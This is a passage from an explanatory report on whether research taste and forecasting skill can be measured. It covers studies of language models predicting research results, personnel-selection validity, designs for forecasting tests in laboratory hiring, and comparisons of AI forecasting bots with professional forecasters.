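At least two experts attempted each task, but the study compares models with the best of them, so it doesn't show whether some experts are reliably better than others. The strongest experimenters began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The study provides little evidence about originality, because all the experts' final submissions adapted or combined published methods, as did the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified.

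*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether people and language models could predict, without running experiments, which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. On pairs of ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing, while a language model trained on past results was right 64.4% of the time. The researchers also tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas, which it could not have memorized. According to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), even small models can beat the leading ones at such comparisons after training. If so, much of this skill may be knowing which kinds of methods have tended to win, and software can learn that from the published record.

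Strategic taste has no agreed right answer, so researchers have used human opinion as the standard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and the organizers kept only strongly held judgements. It reached 77% on the 92 pairs of proposals with the widest gaps in score, and the best AI model agreed with the researchers on 60% of those pairs.

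These agreement rates limit how accurate the researchers could have been. If each pair has a truly better proposal and each researcher independently picks it with probability a, two researchers agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 53% then implies that a is about 62%, or lower if researchers share some of the same mistakes. The 77% agreement rate allows an accuracy of about 87%, but it applies only to pairs chosen because people felt sure about them. Many of the other pairs may have been nearly equal in quality, which would lower agreement even among researchers with good taste.

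Measures based on what the field does next have a different weakness, because they would also give a low score to a model that proposed something better than the field pursued. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six AI models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the researchers' ideas. *TastyBench* used the rate at which papers gather citations, and says this measure may be flawed.

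The largest test of people comes from MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants who judged a hypothetical research project. Mentors shortlisted 47% of those in the top category and 12% of those in the bottom category. A shortlisted applicant had a 63% chance of outscoring one who was not shortlisted, about the same as for the programme's general score for skills and experience (62%). The two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), so the test measured something different from the general score.

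It is less clear whether the test measured taste. The outcome was the mentors' choice of applicants, not the quality of later research. Mentors also seem to have seen the test results, which could have influenced their choice. The 24 applicants whom the programme flagged for misusing AI tools scored as well on average as those in the top category. MATS could make a test like this much more informative by comparing the scores with what its fellows produce over the next few years.

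### Predicting an answer and choosing a question

Differences in how well people predict research results are reliable enough to separate careless forecasters from competent ones. The evidence for such differences among professional researchers is limited, and consists mainly of a small correlation between academics' accuracy on one question and their accuracy on others in a single 15-minute survey. None of these studies ranked researchers on one set of experiments and then checked the ranking on another set a year later.

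Predicting results is also probably not the same ability as choosing a fruitful question. Suppose project A has a 90% chance of a result worth 1 unit, and project B has a 10% chance of a result worth 30. Someone who forecasts both chances perfectly still needs to estimate what the results would be worth to see that B has the higher expected value (3 against 0.9). The 53% agreement rate suggests that experienced researchers often disagree about that worth.

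A good experiment may be one whose result is hard to predict. Learning the outcome of a 50% event improves the expected log score by 0.69, while learning the outcome of a 99% event improves it by only 0.06. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that forecasting skill helps by showing which experiments aren't worth running. But their AI models were better than the experts at designing experiments, even though the models' errors in predicting the results were still only halfway between a simple baseline and the minimum possible. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't give the experts the prediction task, so the comparison shows only that someone can be very good at running a research project without being able to predict most of its results.

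The two abilities probably overlap, since a person who badly misjudges the odds will also waste money on hopeless projects. The size of the overlap is unknown, because none of these studies measured both in the same people.

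## How a research organization could assess foresight in hiring

Nobody knows how much better good forecasters are at research, so a laboratory that hires for foresight is partly guessing. But psychologists have measured how well other hiring methods work, which gives a benchmark for a forecasting test.

### What ordinary hiring methods achieve

For more than 20 years, employers relied on a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, which put the validity of cognitive ability tests, structured interviews and work samples at just over 0.5. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers against a fixed standard. A work sample is a piece of the job, such as debugging a program. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that most of these figures were much too high.

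The problem was a statistical correction. Researchers can usually measure job performance only among people who were hired. If the employer used the test to choose them, their scores vary less than applicants' scores do, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance. Earlier reviewers raised their estimates to compensate, but they based the size of the correction on studies of applicants. About 80% of the studies had instead tested existing employees, most of whom had been hired without the test. Those employees' scores had probably lost little variation, so the correlations needed little correction.

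An employer can convert a validity into an expected benefit with a short formula:

expected gain = r × z̄

Here r is the validity and z̄ is the average standard score of the people selected, measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. The gain is in standard deviations of job performance. The formula works because performance is r times the test score plus a part that the test can't predict, which averages zero among the people selected.

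If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% of applicants average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Hiring them gives an expected gain of 0.88 standard deviations if the assessment has a validity of 0.5, and 0.18 if it has a validity of 0.1. These figures assume a large pool and that everyone offered a job accepts. With only ten applicants, the best one averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the gain shrinks further if that person declines.

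The table applies the formula to the revised estimates. The low-end figure is the validity that about 90% of workplaces should exceed.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end | Gain from hiring the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
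| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.12 |

The figure for cognitive ability has since fallen again. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 113 studies from this century that puts it at 0.23, which would reduce the gain to 0.40. One suggested reason for the drop is that modern jobs involve more teamwork, which depends less on reasoning ability.

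Critics replied that the correction can still matter in studies of existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only where an employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer, using something very similar to the test. A famous laboratory may be that selective, so the revised figures could be somewhat low for it. The figures also come from ratings of overall performance in many kinds of job, so they may not apply to research.

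The methods at the top of the table are based on the content of the particular job, which is a reason to ask a battery chemist to forecast battery experiments instead of elections. The low-end figures also show that a carelessly designed interview may predict very little.

### From accurate forecasts to good research

The Forecasting Proficiency Test explains about 60% of the variance in people's accuracy on month-ahead questions, a correlation of 0.77. The top 10% of scorers should therefore be, on average, 1.36 standard deviations more accurate on such questions than the average applicant. But a laboratory is hiring people to do good research, and the correlation weakens with each step from test scores to research quality.

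Suppose accuracy on month-ahead questions correlates at 0.5 with accuracy on the laboratory's own technical questions. That is near the top of the range Tetlock found when political experts moved to longer periods or unfamiliar subjects. Suppose also, as a guess, that technical accuracy correlates at 0.3 with the value of a person's research. If the test relates to research only through these steps, its validity for research is 0.77 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.12. The expected gain falls from 1.36 standard deviations in forecasting to 0.20 in research.

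The true figure could be higher, because the reasoning ability and care that help people on the test may also help them in the laboratory. It could also be lower. If the test correlates at 0.77 with month-ahead accuracy, and month-ahead accuracy correlates at 0.5 with technical accuracy, the correlation between the test and technical accuracy could mathematically be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.93. In *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, Hough and Oswald discuss the general issue of how well what a test measures matches the performance it should predict.

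A forecasting test also has to add information that the laboratory's existing interview doesn't provide. If the two measures are unrelated, their combined validity is the square root of the sum of their squared validities. Adding a test with a validity of 0.12 to a structured interview raises the total from 0.42 to about 0.44, and increases the gain from hiring the top 10% by 0.03 standard deviations. A test with a validity of 0.3 would raise the total to 0.52 and increase the gain by 0.17. These improvements are usually smaller if people who interview well also tend to forecast well. A small gain may still be worth an hour of an applicant's time, but a laboratory shouldn't replace a good structured interview with a forecasting test.

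### Five ways to collect evidence

| Procedure | Main cost | Time to a usable score | Ease of gaming | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short supervised test | An hour per applicant | Same day for reasoning tasks, a month or more for forecasts | Hard, though practice may help | Good for month-ahead accuracy, unknown for research |
| Dated forecasts, with reasons, on the laboratory's own experiments | Staff time to write questions, two or three hours per finalist | Same day for finished but unpublished experiments, weeks or months for new ones | Moderate, through leaks or AI-written reasons | Close to a work sample, but no validity figure of its own |
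| Review of past public predictions | A few hours per candidate | Same day | Easy, because candidates choose what to show | Weak unless the list is complete and other people answered the same questions |
| Trial period | Months of salary and supervision | Months | Hard | Shows real work, but only one or two projects |
| Staff forecasts after hiring | Minutes per forecast, plus record-keeping | A year or more | Easy if people choose and score their own questions | Shows calibration, but comes too late for the first decision |

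The short test is most useful early, for removing the weakest applicants. Forecasts about the laboratory's own experiments suit the final round, when there are few enough candidates to give them all the same background documents and deadline. Candidates may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Interviewers can ask specific questions about the candidates' written reasons for their forecasts, but they should score those reasons against fixed criteria, because people tend to overrate long explanations.

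Past predictions are the easiest evidence to collect and to misread. Candidates choose which predictions to show, and Open Philanthropy points out that people can look accurate by forecasting easy questions. A public account on a forecasting site avoids much of this, since it shows failures as well as successes and the site can compare the candidate's forecasts with other people's on the same questions.

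A trial period gives the fullest view of how someone works, but the success of one project depends heavily on luck. The supervisor can learn more by also asking the person to forecast the outcomes of colleagues' experiments each week. At ten forecasts a week, a three-month trial yields about 130 forecasts.

The investment firm Bridgewater Associates has used forecasting contests to find recruits. A 2024 contest offered $25,000 in prizes and was open to anyone living in the United States. Metaculus explained that the firm hoped to hire people with "measurably more accurate beliefs about the world". The questions opened over three weeks and all resolved within about five. Another contest ran from January to March 2026, and Metaculus reported that the previous one had led to several job offers. Bridgewater says its forecasting competition attracted thousands of applicants from a wide range of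 backgrounds.

A few weeks of questions can't reliably rank the leading forecasters, and prizes for the winner encourage exaggerated forecasts. The contests are easier to defend as a way to find people who would never have applied. In a separate challenge, Bridgewater offered the 2025 winners a job or an internship, subject to conditions (Bridgewater's *Forecasting the Future*). For the 2026 round, its researchers score the forecasts and judge the written analysis for clarity, originality and rigour (Bridgewater's *Submit Your Forecast*). The job offers show that the firm valued the results, but not that contest winners do better work than other recruits.

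### What staff forecasts reveal

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has kept one of the largest published records of staff forecasts. Employees who propose a grant can attach predictions, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in at least two European countries besides the United Kingdom by a certain date. They later mark each prediction true or false, and a dashboard shows them how well calibrated they are.

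Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 2,850 of these forecasts. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had marked 743 true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Staff were well calibrated overall, but only slightly more than half of the eight events they rated above 90% likely happened. If each had really been 95% likely, the chance of three or more misses would have been less than 1%, so the overconfidence is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

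Prieto puts discrimination at 0.037, and about half the predictions came true, so the formula for splitting a Brier score gives a calibration error of only about 0.004. Staff could therefore gain almost nothing by adjusting their confidence. To do much better, they would have to discriminate better by learning more about each grant. Prieto doubts that this would be worth the time, since they write most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

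The record gives each employee useful feedback, but it is a poor way to compare employees because they choose their own questions, forecast different grants and usually score their own forecasts. Their long-range forecasts were about as accurate as their short-range ones, which Prieto suggests may be because people avoid long-range questions that look too hard. Employees also have a reason to sound confident when their write-up argues for a grant.

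GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, also reviewed its staff's forecasts and found that it and its partners were often too optimistic about how long work would take. It planned an annual review and training for researchers. A laboratory could easily copy this without ranking its staff, because people who learn that their projects usually finish late can plan better.

To compare individuals, the laboratory would need several colleagues to forecast the same milestones and someone else to judge whether they were met. Staff at Open Philanthropy typically wrote three to eight predictions per grant. At that rate, 20 shared projects would yield about 60 to 160 questions, enough to identify a colleague whose forecasts are usually off by 20 percentage points, but not to rank the good forecasters.

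### Five questions a laboratory could ask

A battery laboratory could give its finalists questions like these, with the same background documents for everyone.

| Question | What the answers reveal |
|---|---|
| Last month we charged and discharged twelve cells 500 times with a new electrolyte. What share of its capacity did the median cell keep? Give your 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. | Knowledge of the field and an honest sense of uncertainty. The result is unpublished, so the laboratory can score the answer the same day. |
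| Next month we will test additives A and B in identical cells. How likely is it that the cells with A keep more capacity after 300 cycles? | Ability to choose between options. General optimism about batteries doesn't help. |
| Here are the first 50 cycles of an old test. How likely is it that the cells kept 80% of their capacity to cycle 500? Here are the next 50 cycles. How likely is it now? | How well the person responds to evidence, including whether they change their mind by too much or too little. |
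| What average price for battery packs will a named industry survey report this year? The past prices and an AI forecast are attached. | Whether the person can improve on a trend and a machine, and whether they know when to leave a good forecast alone. |
| How likely is each of these ten claims about sodium-ion cells in 2028? What do you think our staff's median answer was? | Whether someone who disagrees with the laboratory knows what its researchers believe. |

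Five answers are far too few to rank applicants. Fifty independent yes-or-no questions with probabilities near 50% can distinguish a perfect forecaster from one whose estimates are typically 28 percentage points off, and questions with numerical answers do this somewhat better. The laboratory should write about ten of each kind, from different projects, so that one surprising result doesn't decide every score. It should also ask current staff the same questions before anyone knows the answers. If the researchers whose judgement it trusts most can't beat a simple baseline, the questions probably won't identify good applicants either.

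### Small samples and unfair results

A laboratory could check whether its forecasting test works by comparing hires' scores with their later research, but few laboratories hire enough people. If the true correlation is 0.3, a laboratory needs about 85 hires for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant one. If the true correlation is 0.1, it needs about 780. Hiring only high scorers makes the correlation harder to detect, since a correlation of 0.3 among all applicants falls to about 0.13 among the top tenth. To avoid this, the laboratory could hire without looking at the scores for a few years. Several laboratories could also pool their results to get a larger sample.

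The lack of such evidence is also a legal risk. Under American civil rights law, an employer whose test excludes one racial group much more often than another may have to show that the test is job-related. By a common rule of thumb, a group's pass rate is a warning sign if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate.

The average gap between Black and white people's scores is 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive ability tests, 0.67 on work samples and 0.23 on structured interviews, according to Sackett and colleagues. If scores follow bell curves, a cut-off that admits 10% of white applicants admits about 2% of Black applicants on the cognitive test and 6.5% on the interview, and both fail the four-fifths rule. A lower cut-off that admits 75% of white applicants admits about 45% of Black applicants on the cognitive test and 67% on the interview, so only the interview meets the rule.

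The reasoning tasks that predict forecasting accuracy closely resemble cognitive ability tests, so an employer should expect a similar gap until it has checked. With such a gap, rejecting only the weakest quarter of applicants could still cause a problem. Questions about the laboratory's own experiments are easier to defend as relevant to the job, though they may favour people who trained at similar laboratories. The employer can also give more weight to other methods. When Sackett and colleagues combined six common selection methods, dropping the cognitive test lowered the validity only from 0.61 to 0.56.

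Recruiting through forecasting contests can narrow or widen the pool of candidates. Most of the Good Judgment Project's entrants, for example, were men. An open contest with no degree requirement might draw a wider pool than recruiting through a laboratory's usual contacts, but the organizer has to look at who enters as well as who wins.

### When forecasting competes with building

Some good forecasters may never build anything, and some excellent builders estimate probabilities poorly. For both groups, the gain formula suggests that a forecasting score with a validity of 0.12 should rarely outweigh a strong work sample.

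An employee who spends ten minutes on each of five forecasts a month would use only about ten hours a year, but would need almost seven years to answer 400 questions.

A greater danger is that rewarding accuracy changes the research. Scientists whose promotion depends on forecasting their own results have a reason to choose experiments with predictable outcomes. They can also make a forecast come true, for example by finishing late after predicting a delay. It is safer to score people on their forecasts of colleagues' projects and keep those scores out of decisions about pay. This weakens the incentive to forecast carefully, but the forecasts are more honest and people stay willing to try experiments that may fail.

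### Candidates who use AI

Since early 2024, the AI company Anthropic has given engineering candidates a take-home test in which they make a program run faster on a simulated chip. More than 1,000 candidates have taken it, and dozens of them now work there. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes how the company's own models kept beating the test. Claude Opus 4 outperformed most applicants within the four-hour limit, so Hume redesigned the test and cut the limit to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human performance in that time.

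Hume decided against banning AI, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and engineers use AI at work. A harder problem failed as a test because it resembled one that many engineers had already faced, and Opus 4.5 could draw on their experience. Opus 4.5 could not solve the puzzles in the next version, which used a tiny, unfamiliar programming language. Hume reports that scores match the quality of candidates' past work, but regrets that the test no longer resembles the job. Stronger models have appeared since, so the puzzles may not distinguish candidates for long.

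Hume's evidence that the original test worked is encouraging but informal, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done. The top scorer from an early group quickly solved a problem that was blocking a product launch, and several of the best engineers came straight from university.

An applicant who gives a take-home forecasting question, such as one about next month's inflation, to a good AI forecaster may now get an answer as accurate as a superforecaster's, so the score measures access to software as much as judgement. An employer can supervise the test and ban AI, which shows what applicants can do alone, or give everyone the same AI tool, which is closer to the job. Either way, it has to tell applicants the rule. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* asks applicants not to use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless the company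 has said they may.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI forecasting bots answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Live tournaments like these are better evidence than tests on questions that have already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the answers can leak in such tests.

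The organizers choose the ten best bots using other questions, combine their forecasts, and compare the result with the professionals' combined forecast. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, and it is negative when the professionals did better. A score of −20 is like giving a 41% chance to an outcome that happened, when the professionals gave it 50%.

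| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the spring round, with 99 shared questions, the 95% interval for the score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been slightly better. Metaculus reports that the professionals won 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot. By summer, only four did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the gap between the teams in that round. These results are good evidence that the best bots together now forecast about as well as a team of excellent human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

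ForecastBench provides weaker evidence for a similar conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

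Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely updated, although they normally rely on teamwork and updating. It also suspects that some systems copy prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Both objections are fair, and the second is consistent with Dominus's finding that no entrant had demonstrably beaten those prices.

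Good Judgment's positive evidence is weaker. The company cites a *Financial Times* test in which superforecasters beat the market on American interest rate decisions and an AI system did no better than the market. In September 2025, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% when the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. Their Brier score on that question was less than 0.01 better than the market's. Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large lead in the Metaculus tournaments, which had shrunk to almost nothing by summer.

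### Which human foresight is still worth hiring for

Skill at forecasting public events over the next few months is now worth much less to an employer, because software can do it cheaply. De Neufville, a professional forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour.

People may still forecast the effects of decisions better than AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, but they had no recent measurement. The institute uses the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI can predict causes, and researchers can reload a saved game, change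 one thing and see what happens. A laboratory can similarly run an experiment with and without a change, so it can score candidates' forecasts of the effects of decisions more easily than a government could.

AI progress is another weak spot, for people as well as machines. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. One miss Alexander lists is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Someone who could anticipate such advances would be very valuable to a laboratory, but a single surprising advance isn't enough to distinguish that person from an optimist.

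The case for human judgement where data are scarce is less certain. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines rely on the past, and that people will keep an advantage when conditions are changing quickly. De Neufville used to hold a similar view, but now believes that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long, and that AI can do that analysis. Both have a commercial interest, and tournaments so far have included too few questions where data are scarce to settle the disagreement.

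De Neufville also thinks the harder problem may now be how to use forecasts, since decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would change its likelihood. A researcher who asks the right question, notices that the AI has misunderstood an experiment, and knows what to do with the answer may be more valuable than one who can forecast as well as the AI. Much of this is research taste, which is harder to score than forecasting.

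An employer can measure one part of foresight by giving every candidate the same AI forecast and scoring how much they improve it. Each candidate's result is the AI's Brier score minus their own, so anyone who copies the AI gets zero and anyone who makes the forecast worse gets a negative number. Candidates still do best, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe, because they can't affect the AI's score.

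This test needs more questions as AI forecasts improve. If the AI is typically off by ten percentage points, showing that a candidate can correct it completely takes 400 questions with probabilities near 50%, and more if the errors are smaller. The employer can shorten the test by choosing the kinds of question on which the AI has done worst.
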